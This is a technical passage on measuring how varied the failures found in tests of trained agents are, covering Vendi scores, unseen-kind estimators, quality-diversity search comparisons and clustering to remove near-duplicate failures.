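VS_q = (Σ λᵢ^q)^(1 ÷ (1 − q))

As q approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary Vendi score. With q = 2 and firm groups, it equals 1 ÷ Σ pᵢ², the effective-number form of the Gini-Simpson index. As q goes to infinity, it approaches the reciprocal of the largest eigenvalue. The table gives the scores by cause for the robot's original log and for the log with 88 extra late-braking collisions.

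| Order q | 12 failures (10 and 2) | 100 failures (98 and 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.94 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.04 |
| Infinite | 1.20 | 1.02 |

Low orders give more weight to rare items, and the infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* recommends an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and the infinite order for detecting duplication. A low order is better for a search meant to expose defects, because a defect that causes many failures then hides the others less.

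### How the choice of similarity decides the answer

The same 12 robot failures have very different Vendi scores depending on what the tester compares. In the table, two failures have similarity 1 if they match in the stated respect and 0 otherwise. The robot's speed and distance from the kerb serve as a proxy for its trajectory. In the grid of speed and distance, one cell holds three failures, two cells hold two each, and five hold one each.

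| What the tester compares | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| Input (the test case) | 12.00 |
| Trajectory (same cell of speed and kerb distance) | 7.24 |
| Cause | 1.57 |
| Final outcome | 1.00 |

All four figures are correct, but only the third concerns defects, and a tester can calculate it only after establishing the causes, when the tester could just count them. In practice, testers compare inputs or trajectories because these are in the log, so a high score shows that the inputs or trajectories vary. Friedman and Dieng present the free choice of similarity function as a strength, but for defect counting it means that readers cannot interpret a Vendi score without knowing which function produced it.

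When failures have numerical descriptors, a common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(i, j) = exp(−d(i, j)² ÷ 2σ²)

As in the Soft QD Score, the kernel width σ sets how far apart two failures must be to count as different. It can even decide which of two sets is more diverse:

| Kernel width σ | Vendi score of 0, 0, 1, 1 | Vendi score of 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.94 |
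| 1 | 1.64 | 1.47 |

With a narrow kernel, the score is close to the number of distinct points. It doesn't count exact copies as separate failures, but it counts near-duplicates as fully different if the kernel is narrower than the small gaps between them. With a wide kernel, neighbouring points merge and the two middle failures mostly make the set more concentrated, so the set with duplicates scores higher. Testers should report the score for several widths, or choose the width from evidence such as how much the descriptor varies when the same test case runs repeatedly.

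Coverage and the Vendi score can rank the same searches differently, as Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization*. One task was to arrange coloured circles to resemble a target image in varied ways. Their own method, STCH-Set, had the highest coverage, 6.31 percent, and a Vendi score of 4.19. SQUAD, the algorithm that Hedayatian and Nikolaidis built on the Soft QD Score, covered 5.68 percent but had a Vendi score of 5.49. The difference in coverage was larger in a task with generated images and seven descriptors, where Dominated Novelty Search covered 10.2 percent with a Vendi score of 1.38 and SQUAD covered 6.0 percent with a Vendi score of 1.83.

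Coverage and the Vendi score can disagree because coverage gives every filled cell the same weight, however close the cells are to each other, while the Vendi score depends on how the results are distributed and how far apart they are. Lin and colleagues also report a quality-weighted Vendi score, which is the Vendi score multiplied by the average quality of the results. Applied to failures, this score would rise with severity as well as variety, so a tester could not tell from the score alone which had increased.

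### Estimating the kinds not yet seen

Ecologists who survey a forest see only some of its species, and they use the rare species in their sample to estimate how many they missed. Böhme applied this idea to fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to make it fail. Each input corresponds to an animal caught in the survey, and whatever the tester counts, such as crash types or paths through the code, corresponds to species.

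Suppose that a tester has sorted 200 agent failures into 12 groups, of which four contain a single failure and two contain exactly two. Let n be the number of failures, f₁ the number of groups seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is:

f₁ ÷ n = 4 ÷ 200 = 2 percent

One way to see why this works is to set aside each of the 200 failures in turn and check whether the other 199 include one of the same kind. For four of the 200 failures, there is no match.

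The 2 percent applies to the next failure rather than the next run. If the search needed 10,000 runs to find the 200 failures, the chance that the next run reveals a new kind of failure is 4 ÷ 10,000, or 0.04 percent. The estimate is rough in small samples. Böhme cites a proof that its mean squared error is below 1 ÷ n, which for 200 failures guarantees only that the typical error is below about 7 percentage points. The delivery robot's 12 failures include no kind seen only once, so the estimate is zero, but the robot could still have a third defect.

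The Chao1 estimator gives a lower limit on the total number of kinds. With S kinds observed:

Chao1 = S + ((n − 1) ÷ n) × f₁² ÷ (2f₂)

In the example, the estimate is 12 + 0.995 × 16 ÷ 4, or about 16, so the tester should expect the search to have missed at least four kinds. If no kind appears exactly twice, f₁(f₁ − 1) ÷ 2 replaces the last fraction.

The formula comes from comparing how many kinds one would expect to see zero times, once and twice. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the expected numbers are:

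- E₀ = Σ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ
- E₁ = Σ n pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹
- E₂ = Σ (n(n − 1) ÷ 2) pᵢ² (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻²

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that E₀ is at least ((n − 1) ÷ n) × E₁² ÷ (2E₂). The two sides are equal if all kinds have the same probability. Chao1 uses the observed f₁ and f₂ in place of E₁ and E₂. If some of the missing kinds are much rarer than others, the true total may be far above the estimate.

In one of Böhme's tests, the estimator underestimated the total number of paths. Ten fuzzing campaigns on libxml2, a library that reads XML files, found an average of 6,672 paths in 48 hours. This was an estimated 67 percent of the total, which implies roughly 9,900 paths. After 800 hours, the average had reached 10,846.

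These estimates require the complete log, including duplicates. If the tester keeps only one failure from each of the 12 groups, every kind appears exactly once. Good-Turing then gives a 100 percent chance that the next failure is of a new kind, and Chao1 gives at least 72 kinds. The same happens with an archive that stores one elite per cell, if each cell counts as a kind.

The estimate also depends on the tester's grouping rule, because it counts kinds as that rule defines them. If one of the two-failure groups contained two unrelated failures, the log would have 13 groups, six seen once and one seen twice, and Chao1 would rise from 16 to about 31. If the rule splits one defect into several groups, Chao1 may predict more groups even when no further defect exists. The estimate covers only kinds that the search could reach. Böhme compares this limit to a net that cannot catch species smaller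 than its mesh. A search that always places the obstacle on the robot's right will never find the left-side defect, and no estimate from its log will include it.

### Why a search that learns breaks the estimates

Good-Turing and Chao1 assume that each failure is an independent draw and that the probability of each kind of failure stays the same. Random testing satisfies both assumptions, but MAP-Elites does not, because every addition to its archive changes what it is likely to find next.

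Continuing the example, suppose the search stores one of the four failures that are alone in their group, then alters it 20 times and gets 20 more failures of the same kind. Only three kinds have now appeared once, so the Good-Turing estimate falls from 4 ÷ 200, or 2 percent, to 3 ÷ 220, or 1.4 percent, even though the 20 added failures give no information about the other missing kinds. New kinds may also suddenly become easier to find, because a single new test case can open up a region of failures that the search could almost never reach before.

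Fuzzers that keep inputs which reach new code have this problem too. In a campaign against an image library, the number of paths Böhme's fuzzer had found seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 shortly before six hours, but then rose sharply and reached 5,392 after a week. An estimate made just before the rise would have suggested that the campaign was nearly complete.

Böhme found that this adaptive bias faded in long campaigns, because a fuzzer that discovers almost nothing new keeps altering the same inputs and its probabilities stabilize. By the same reasoning, MAP-Elites would sample from fixed probabilities once its elites stopped changing. But the bias was greatest in the first 12 hours, when the fuzzer ran about 64 million inputs. Searches for failures in trained agents are often far shorter, like the 10,000 runs in the robot-arm study, and may end while their probabilities are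 still changing.

In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the standard estimators systematically and substantially underestimate the risk that an undiscovered error remains. If an engineer stops a campaign when the estimated risk reaches an acceptable level, the campaign may need to run orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk reaches that level.

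One correction uses the order in which results were logged. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (*Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, 2024) take a short stretch of a campaign, during which the probabilities change little, and shuffle its results. The shuffled stretch resembles a sample with fixed probabilities, so the usual estimator applies. They repeat this for many stretches and fit a line to the trend to predict future discoveries. On four of five programs, their predictions had at most a tenth of the error of a standard method. A longer stretch contains more data, but the probabilities also change more during it, and an agent search with only a few hundred failures may not have enough of them in any stretch.

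Another proposal is to wait until the number of kinds that have appeared once, f₁, equals the number that have appeared twice. If all kinds are equally likely, f₁ is from then on an upper limit on the number of kinds still missing. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (February 2026), Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues plan to test whether adaptive bias is also negligible at that point. They intend to compare fuzzers that learn with fuzzers that do not, and to use artificial programs whose correct total is known. They published the plan before they had results. In the example of 200 failures, four kinds have appeared once and two have appeared twice, so the search has not reached this point.

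Estimates can also be too high when one run shows several new kinds at once. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an invented program whose hundredth run enters a long, unexplored branch. The number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and Good-Turing gives an impossible probability of 10.21. Their method instead counts the runs that contain at least one such element. There are 3 among the 100 runs, so the estimate is 3 percent. The same problem arises with language-model agents if testers give each run several labels. A single run in which an agent misreads a column, skips a check and reports a false total could add three new labels.

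For a search such as MAP-Elites, the safest way to use these estimators is to draw a separate set of test cases at random, run the agent on them and apply the formulas only to the failures that result. This restores fixed probabilities but can require many runs. If the agent fails in one random test case out of 50, collecting 200 failures takes about 10,000 runs. The result also applies only to the distribution that produced the random test cases, which may include very few of the unusual situations that a guided search is designed to find.

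## Experiments comparing search methods by the diversity of their failures

Since 2024, researchers have used measures like these to compare ways of searching for failures. They typically give each method the same agent and the same number of runs, then measure how varied the results are. The rankings depend on how researchers define variety. For example, MAP-Elites scored well above random testing in one study of Lunar Lander and well below it in another.

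### Policy testing as a quality-diversity search

Mazouni and colleagues were the first to treat the testing of a trained policy as a quality-diversity search. Their 2024 study used three simulated tasks:

- In Lunar Lander, each test case set the initial push on the spacecraft. The policy failed if the craft crashed or left the screen.
- In Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot crosses an obstacle course. Each test case was a list of 15 sections, which could be flat ground, a pit, steps or a stump. The policy failed if the robot's body hit the ground.
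- In Taxi, a policy collects a passenger on an 18 by 13 map and drives to a destination. Each test case set the two starting positions and the destination. The policy failed if it drove into a wall or took an illegal action, such as dropping off a passenger it had not picked up.

The researchers compared random testing and MAP-Elites with two other methods. MDPFuzz, a fuzzer for trained policies, alters earlier test cases and favours those that take the policy through unfamiliar sequences of states. Novelty Search ignores severity and favours runs whose descriptors are far from those already found.

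The researchers gave each search 5,000 runs, repeated it with ten random seeds, and reported the medians. They used two measures of diversity, each applied to all runs and to failures alone. The first was the number of filled cells in a 50 by 50 grid of behaviour descriptors. The second was the average distance from a run's final state to its three nearest neighbours. The second does not use the descriptors, so it served as a check on conclusions drawn from the grid.

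The table gives each method's results relative to random testing. The figures for failures in Lunar Lander and for MAP-Elites in Taxi are the largest differences the study reports.

| Method | Failures, Lunar Lander | Failure cells, Lunar Lander | Failures, Bipedal Walker | Failures, Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | +206% | +189% | +30% | +12% |
| Novelty Search | +152% | +138% | +56% | −23% |
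| MDPFuzz | about equal | no clear difference | +17% | −27% |

In Bipedal Walker and Taxi, no method differed clearly from random testing in the number of failure cells.

### The Lunar Lander result

After about 2,000 runs, MAP-Elites and Novelty Search had found more failure cells than the other methods. However, the final states of their failures were up to 30 percent closer together. Mazouni and colleagues suggest this may be because craft that first touched down in different places ended at the same edge of the terrain. MDPFuzz's failures were about 10 percent more spread out in their final states, but the craft had first touched down in similar places.

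The set-up made a shared edge likely because the researchers had fixed the simulator's randomness. Every test case used the same terrain, with the same edges, and only the initial push varied. The policy may have other weaknesses that would appear only on different terrain.

The number of failures may also explain much of both results. MAP-Elites found about 3.1 times as many failures as random testing and filled 2.9 times as many failure cells. For Novelty Search, the figures were 2.5 and 2.4. Both methods therefore filled slightly fewer cells per failure than random testing did. They still found more kinds of failing behaviour within 5,000 runs, which is useful to a tester.

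These multiples probably compare small numbers of failures. Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, ran a Lunar Lander policy from four million evenly spaced initial pushes, and it failed in about 0.5 percent of them. If the policy in the comparison failed at the same rate, random testing would have found about 25 failures in 5,000 runs and MAP-Elites about 75, on a grid of 2,500 cells.

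The distances between final states also depend on the number of failures. If N points are spread evenly over a region with d dimensions, the typical distance to a near neighbour shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d). With 3.1 times as many points, it falls by about 43 percent in two dimensions, 31 percent in three and 17 percent in six. The extra failures alone would therefore produce about the observed fall of up to 30 percent if the final states varied in three dimensions. The shorter distances are weak evidence that the policy kept hitting the same edge, though it may well have done so.

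Ecologists remove this effect by rarefaction, which means comparing samples of equal size. Suppose a search has found n failures, of which nᵢ fall in cell i. If a tester draws m of them at random, the expected number of different cells in the draw is:

expected cells = Σ [1 − C(n − nᵢ, m) ÷ C(n, m)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and each term is the probability that the draw includes at least one failure from cell i. The delivery robot's 12 collisions fall in eight cells. One cell has three collisions, two have two each, and five have one each. Suppose a second search finds only six collisions, in five cells. A random draw of six from the original 12 would cover 0.91 + 2 × 0.77 + 5 × 0.50 = 4.95 cells on average, so the first search covered more cells only because it found more collisions. The calculation requires the full log.

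Even if an equal-sized comparison confirmed that the craft touched down in varied places and then hit one edge, it would not show how many defects caused the failures. There might be one defect, such as the policy always gliding too low. There might instead be two that could send the craft into the same edge, such as misjudging its height after a fast touchdown and firing the wrong engine after a slow one. The four methods could not tell these cases apart because they only searched for failures of a fixed policy.

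### Bipedal Walker, Taxi and the choice of descriptor

In Bipedal Walker, Novelty Search found 56 percent more failures than random testing, but its failures filled about the same number of grid cells. Most of the extra failures therefore repeated behaviours that random testing also found, at least at the resolution of the grid. The final states of all Novelty Search runs, including successful ones, were about 7.5 percent more spread out than those of random testing.

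In Taxi, MDPFuzz found 27 percent fewer failures than random testing, but the final states of its failures were up to 50 percent more spread out. If the final states varied in two dimensions, having fewer failures would by itself increase the distances between them by about 17 percent, so this probably explains only part of the difference. MDPFuzz showed no such advantage in failure cells. So in both Lunar Lander and Taxi, the check without a descriptor led to a different ranking from the grid.

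The original descriptor for Bipedal Walker combined the robot's distance from the goal with the angle of its body. Mazouni and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other pairs, drawn from measurements such as the force at the joints and how often both feet were off the ground. Changing the pair had little effect on the number of failure cells relative to random testing, but it did affect the number of failures, especially for Novelty Search, whose count ranged from about 20 percent below random testing with one pair to 90 percent above it with another. MAP-Elites always found more failures than random testing, by 11.5 to 30 percent.

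Novelty Search is more sensitive to the choice of descriptor because the descriptor is its only guide, whereas MAP-Elites also uses severity. Results for either method are specific to the descriptor used. A researcher who tried only one pair could have concluded that Novelty Search was the best of the four or worse than chance, depending on the pair.

### Random executions and a general descriptor

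The 2024 study fixed the randomness, so each test case led to exactly one run. In a 2026 journal extension, *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues also let chance affect the runs. They used these random runs to define a general descriptor that requires no knowledge of the task, and they varied both the descriptor and the number of runs.

They conclude that quality-diversity search improves the diversity of failures without significantly reducing the number found. This is more cautious than their 2024 conclusion that the approach improved both diversity and number. They also found that the search could work with the general descriptor, so testers could compare methods on a new agent without first designing a descriptor by hand.

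### The MDPFuzz replication

MDPFuzz was the only method in the 2024 comparison designed for testing policies, so its performance affects how impressive the other results are. It keeps a pool of test cases to alter. An altered test case joins the pool if the policy earns less reward on it than on the unaltered one, or if the new sequence of states is unlikely under a statistical model of earlier runs. In the original evaluation, MDPFuzz found more failures with the second rule, which favors novelty, than without it.

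Mazouni and Gotlieb found serious errors in the original software. In one task, the pool stored the state at the end of a run instead of the start, so later test cases began when the run was almost over. They rewrote the program and tested it on seven tasks with 5,000 runs each, alongside random testing and a simpler version without the novelty rule.

Both versions found more failures than random testing in six of the seven tasks and performed about as well as random testing in Lunar Lander. The simpler version found at least as many failures as the full one in every task, including 175 percent more in an aircraft collision-avoidance system and 33 percent more in a driving simulator. The researchers also tried 20 combinations of settings for the novelty rule, and none was clearly best. Calculating novelty more than doubled the total running time in every task except driving. MDPFuzz is therefore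 an easier baseline to beat than the 2024 study assumed, and a fairer comparison would also include the simpler version.

The replication counted failures without distinguishing between kinds. To examine variety, Mazouni and Gotlieb plotted the failing test cases on a two-dimensional map designed to keep similar cases close together. The methods' failures looked similarly distributed in four of the seven tasks. In the driving simulator and a task in which several agents navigate together, random testing found fewer failures than the fuzzers but scattered them more widely. The fuzzers concentrated on clusters that random testing had covered less. These maps can distort distances because they compress many dimensions into two (a driving test case has 406), and the researchers did not calculate a diversity score from them.

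### Varied test cases without varied failures

A method can also try very different test cases without finding different failures. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) proposed Prior Random Testing, which places each new test case in a sparsely tested part of the input space and prioritizes settings that people expect to be hard, such as a high initial speed. They tested agents that failed in fewer than 500 of 100,000 random runs, and they measured diversity by the entropy of 10,000 test cases, including those the agent passed.

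For continuous inputs, this entropy is roughly the logarithm of the volume that the test cases occupy. In Cart Pole, a game about balancing a pole on a moving cart, the entropy was 0.45 for Prior Random Testing, 0.21 for random testing and −4.35 for MAP-Elites. Random testing therefore effectively covered about 96 times the volume that MAP-Elites did (exp(0.21 + 4.35) ≈ 96). In Lunar Lander, it covered about three times the volume.

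This ranking is the reverse of the one from the 2024 grid, but the two are compatible. Once MAP-Elites finds a failure, it repeatedly alters that test case, so its inputs cluster. A small change in the initial push can still make the craft land in a different place, so clustered inputs can fill many behaviour cells. The entropy does not depend on whether the agent fails, so a method could get the highest score without finding any failures.

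For each method, Lin and colleagues also plotted the failures from whichever of 20 repetitions found its first failure soonest. In Cart Pole, the plotted MAP-Elites search found many failures but missed a group in which the cart started near the left end of the track with almost no speed. Lin and colleagues judged that running the search longer would be unlikely to help.

Severity was little use for guiding MAP-Elites in this game, because every successful run earns the same reward. On average, MAP-Elites took 1,617 test cases to find its first failure, compared with 492 for random testing and 63 for Prior Random Testing, which had the advantage of human advice about where to look. In Mountain Car, where failures were not exactly where the researchers had expected, Prior Random Testing took 444 test cases and MDPFuzz took 96.

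When Lin and colleagues trained agents with several algorithms, large blocks of failing test cases appeared in similar places for the same game. Other failures were isolated points. The recurring blocks suggest that some failures depend more on what makes the task hard than on how the agent learned it. But a block, like a cell, is a region of test cases and need not correspond to a single defect.

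### Tests selected to challenge many policies

In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) aimed to find tests that developers could reuse on any policy for the same game. They ran each candidate test on a set of 15 policies and scored it by the share that failed, as long as at least one passed. They grouped the tests into cells by how much the policies' observations varied and how confident the policies were in their actions, and an archive kept the hardest test in each cell.

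The researchers compared this archive with the 2,500 hardest tests chosen without cells, using 20 other policies and four simplified Atari games. They first counted the different observations encountered per test:

| Game | 2,500 hardest tests | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 10.6 | 15.0 |
| Breakout | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Seaquest | 11.3 | 16.2 |
| Space Invaders | 2.3 | 30.9 |

The archive scored higher in every game except Breakout, the simplest of the four. Betten and colleagues suggest that the descriptor may suit Breakout poorly, or that the hardest tests in that game were already varied. Longer runs tend to contain more observations, so an easier set of tests could score higher just because its runs last longer.

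Their other measure was the entropy of the passes across the 20 policies, which is highest, at about 3.0, when every policy passes equally many tests. Among the hardest Asterix tests, one policy accounted for 91 percent of passes, while the archive's passes were spread almost evenly. The measure is useful for judging whether a test suite favours one policy, but a suite can score well without any variety. One test repeated 2,500 times, and passed by half of the policies, would have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.3, which is higher than the Seaquest archive's 1.6.

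Requiring at least one policy to pass a test guards against counting impossible tasks as agent failures. In Space Invaders, only about 38 percent of the failing test cases that MDPFuzz generated were passed by at least one policy. The researchers suspect that many of the rest were impossible. A search could fill cells with such tests and appear to have found varied failures, even though the agent was not at fault.

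### Excluding failures already on record

Some searches start from failures recorded during the agent's training, and may only rediscover those. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) trained a model on the training log to predict how a run will unfold. A search uses these predictions to choose 50 test cases for the real simulator. To count only new failures, the researchers excluded any whose test case matched that of a recorded failure to four decimal places.

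This rule made a large difference in DonkeyCar, a driving task. A genetic algorithm that altered recorded failures under the model's guidance found an average of 36.8 failures per search, but 33.0 of them were replays. The 3.8 new failures fell into an average of 1.1 groups of similar driving behaviour. When the same model instead ranked 3,000 newly drawn test cases, the search found an average of 12.2 new failures in 4.8 groups. A raw count would have favoured the genetic algorithm. The rule removes only exact replays, so a slightly altered version of a known failure still counts as new.

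Xu and colleagues divided the failures into every number of groups from 2 to 40 and counted how many groups each method reached. With ranking, their model covered the most groups at almost every setting in two of the three tasks. In DonkeyCar, several rival models led when there were few groups, and DreamTest led when there were many. Reporting the whole range makes such reversals visible. The researchers caution that the groups are only proxies for distinct faults and root causes.

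*The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) searches for test cases that are both likely to fail and different from those already selected. It too measures difference only between inputs.

### What a comparison can rank

The studies measured the variety of different things:

| Study | What counted as diverse | Which runs counted |
|---|---|---|
| Mazouni and colleagues, 2024 | Behaviour cells and distances between final states | All runs, then failures only |
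| Mazouni and Gotlieb | Spread of test cases on a flat map | Failures only |
| Lin and colleagues | Entropy of test cases | All runs |
| Betten and colleagues | Observations per test and evenness of passes | All runs of the selected tests |
| Xu and colleagues | Groups of similar behaviour | New failures only |

A comparison with a fixed budget and enough repetitions can establish which search method spreads its results more widely under the chosen measure. One method's results can also provide a partial check on whether another has missed failures, as MAP-Elites did at the left end of the track in Cart Pole.

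None of the comparisons can establish how many defects a method found, because nobody knew how many the agents had. The failures that MAP-Elites missed in Cart Pole might come from a separate defect or from one it had already exposed elsewhere on the track. Its coverage and entropy would be the same either way, although only in the first case would it have missed a defect.

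## Grouping failures and removing near-duplicates

Many testers report the number of "unique failures" instead of a measure of spread. They usually get this number from a clustering algorithm, which groups similar items without labelled examples. The number depends on what the tester compares, how the tester turns it into numerical data and when the algorithm stops splitting groups. Testers also use clustering with a finer tolerance to remove near-duplicates, which are failures that differ in detail but count as the same under a stated rule.

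### From a log to a list of groups

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose what to compare: the settings of the test case, the trajectory (the agent's positions over time) or the moments around the failure.
2. Turn each failure into a list of numbers, with the same length and comparable units for all failures.
3. Reduce the number of dimensions if the lists are long.
4. Run a clustering algorithm.
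5. Choose the number of groups, or a distance that determines it.
6. Keep one or more failures from each group for people to inspect.

The first choice, which part of a failure to compare, limits what the groups can mean. Grouping by setting can separate failures that come from the same mistake, because the agent can make that mistake in very different settings. A whole trajectory includes a long stretch before anything went wrong, while the last few steps may omit the original error.

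A trajectory of 200 positions on a map is a list of 400 numbers. Testers often shorten such lists with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the failures vary most and describes each failure by its position along a few of them. PCA can discard evidence of a rare defect, because a detail that distinguishes two failures from 200 others adds little to the variation.

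The last step is to choose which failures to keep from each group. The failure nearest the middle is the most typical, but the most severe one may be the most urgent. Keeping only one assumes that the others add nothing.

### K-means, DBSCAN and the silhouette score

K-means requires the tester to choose the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres, often at random, and assigns each failure to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its members and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the sum of squared distances between failures and their centres. The algorithm assigns every failure to a group, even a failure that resembles no other, and different starting centres can lead to different groups.

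DBSCAN, a density-based algorithm, requires a distance ε and a minimum number of neighbours instead of k. If enough failures lie within ε of a given failure, they start a group. The group then adds the neighbours of any member that also has enough of them. DBSCAN labels failures that end up in no group as outliers. It can find groups of any shape, but a chain of small steps can join failures that are far apart. Huang and colleagues, who group written explanations of failures, therefore also check how similar the members of each group are overall.

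The tester must also decide whether outliers count. *PEARL* (2026), a training method for agents that act over many turns, uses a related algorithm, HDBSCAN, to find recurring failure patterns and treats isolated observations as noise. This suits a search for common mistakes, but it would also treat a defect that has caused only one failure as noise.

Testers often choose k by the silhouette score, which compares how close a failure is to its own group and to the nearest other group. Let a be the failure's average distance to the other members of its group, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then:

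s = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the failure fits its group well, a score near 0 means it lies between two groups, and a negative score suggests it belongs in another group. A failure alone in its group scores 0 by convention. The tester averages the scores over all failures for each value of k and picks the k with the highest average. Because the score requires at least two groups, this procedure cannot show that all the failures are of one kind.

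*When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (Teng, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested the score on simulated networks with three or eight known groups. Choosing the number of groups with the highest average score gave the right number when the groups were well separated and equal in size. It often gave too few when one group held most of the network, because merging small groups raised the average. It sometimes gave too many in sparse networks, because single points split off. Failure logs are not networks, but the bias toward too few groups can affect them too, because the average gives every item equal weight and so large groups dominate it. A defect that causes few failures is therefore the most likely to be merged into a larger group.

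### Trajectory groups in Indago and Indago-Nexus

*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) introduced the form of trajectory clustering that later studies of trained agents adopted. Its tool, Indago, trains a second network on an agent's training log to predict whether a test case will make the agent fail. A search alters test cases to raise the predicted probability of failure, and the agent runs only on the most promising ones.

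They tested one agent that parked a car, one that made a simulated two-legged robot (Humanoid) walk, and one that drove a car along generated tracks. For the two cars, the trajectory was the position over time; for the robot, it was the height of the body, which shows when the robot falls. They added zeros to the shorter trajectories until all had the same length, then applied K-means with k from 2 upwards. To avoid adding groups because of random fluctuations, they accepted a larger k only if its silhouette score was at least 20 percent above the best so far. The score cannot exceed 1, so if two groups already score above about 0.83, the rule cannot add a third.

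Biagiola and Tonella pooled the failures from all their search methods before clustering, which let them measure every method against the same groups. The table compares two of these methods: hill climbing, which improves one test case step by step, and a genetic algorithm, which mixes and alters a population of test cases. Both started from test cases that the agent had failed during training.

| Task | Failures, genetic | Groups reached, genetic | Failures, hill climbing | Groups reached, hill climbing |
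|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 27 | 52% | 13 | 66% |
| Humanoid | 4 | 75% | 3 | 80% |
| Driving | 42 | 70% | 11 | 100% |

The genetic algorithm found more failures in every task but reached fewer groups. In the driving task, its failing tracks were spread almost evenly over the input groups (98 percent of the maximum entropy), but most of the resulting trajectories fell into the same group (13 percent of the maximum).

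*The Pursuit of Diversity* (November 2025) presented Indago-Nexus, which adds distance from earlier test cases as a second aim of Indago's search. The search calculates that distance from inputs alone, but the study obtained its final count of unique failures by clustering trajectories, with the same K-means procedure, zero-padding and 20 percent rule. It used the same three agents and ran each method 50 times per agent.

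In Parking, Indago-Nexus found a median of 10 failures in 7 groups, while Indago found 14.5 failures in 5 groups. Sample size cannot explain this difference, because the method with fewer failures had more groups. In the driving task, Indago-Nexus found a median of 5.5 groups and Indago found 3. In Humanoid, both methods found one group, but Indago-Nexus had a median of only one failure and Indago had two.

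The choice of baseline favoured Indago-Nexus. The researchers compared it with Indago's genetic algorithm because that version had found the most failures in the original study. But Biagiola and Tonella had recommended hill climbing for finding varied failures, so hill climbing would have been harder to beat on the number of failure groups.

The counts also rest on few failures per group. If a run finds 10 failures in 7 groups, at least four of those groups contain only one failure from that run. In the driving task, the interquartile range of the group count across Indago-Nexus's 50 runs was six, which is larger than the median count. The stopping rule may add to this variation, because a small change in the silhouette score can determine whether the procedure accepts several more groups at once.

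### Why more failures can mean fewer kinds

When a search that maximises the probability of failure reaches a block of failing settings, like those Lin and colleagues found, the easiest way to find more failures is to alter the test cases inside that block. The failure count then rises while the search stays in one region. In Parking, Indago's failing test cases had a median input entropy of zero, so in at least half of its runs, all the failing test cases fell into one group of inputs. The median for Indago-Nexus was 64 percent of the maximum.

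A search that must also choose test cases far from earlier ones misses some easy failures while exploring elsewhere, and it does not always find more kinds of failure. With one version of Indago-Nexus, always choosing the driving test most likely to fail produced 50 failures in six groups, while balancing likelihood of failure against distance from earlier tests produced 30 failures in five groups.

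### Removing near-duplicates

Almanee, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *SCENORITA*, built a duplicate detector into a search for violations by Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. The violations were collisions, speeding, spending too long between lanes, and accelerating or braking too sharply. For each collision, the detector takes eight features at the first moment of contact:

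- the car's location, speed and heading;
- the side of the car where the collision occurs;
- the other road user's type, size, speed and heading.

For the other violations, it uses the car's location, speed and heading, and the violation's duration and size. DBSCAN then groups the violations, with ε set automatically. Almanee and colleagues also tried K-means but found the structure and quality of its groups unsatisfactory.

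| Violation | All | After removing duplicates | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 411 | 386 | 6% |
| Speeding | 25 | 21 | 16% |
| Unsafe lane change | 497 | 291 | 41% |
| Fast acceleration | 212 | 132 | 38% |
| Hard braking | 223 | 196 | 12% |
| Total | 1,368 | 1,026 | 25% |

The detector removed far fewer collisions than unsafe lane changes. Collisions may really have been more varied, but they could also differ on eight features, while unsafe lane changes could differ on only five.

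Removing duplicates also changed the comparison between search methods. Before removal, scenoRITA found 9 percent more violations than a version that, during recombination, could only move other road users between scenarios without changing them. After removal, it found 23 percent more. More than half of scenoRITA's reported advantage therefore depends on the rule for duplicates.

Three of the researchers checked the groups from 18 of the 45 experiments by comparing the same features and replaying the scenarios. This check could reveal different kinds of violation in one group, but not one kind of violation split across several groups. Such splits are likely when the same mistake happens at two junctions, because location is one of the features.

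Some researchers use a fixed rule instead of clustering. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) counts collisions as unique if they differ in point of impact, relative velocity or angle. The count depends on how finely the tester divides each measurement, as it does with the cells of an archive.

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) treats near-duplicates and failure modes as separate problems. It searches for collisions between another car and each of two trained highway-driving policies. To remove near-duplicates, it compares the cars' relative positions and speeds over the last eight steps before impact. It sets the distance threshold using about 100 scenarios that people had judged similar or distinct. This left roughly 200 unique failures for each policy.

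They then described each failure as a sequence of events, such as the other car cutting in, braking and being hit. They measured the distance between two sequences as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. An algorithm linked each failure to its nearest neighbours and identified densely connected groups, which reduced the 200 failures to about 12 patterns. Humeniuk and colleagues avoided DBSCAN because its results can be highly sensitive to its settings and it often leaves many outliers for people to inspect.

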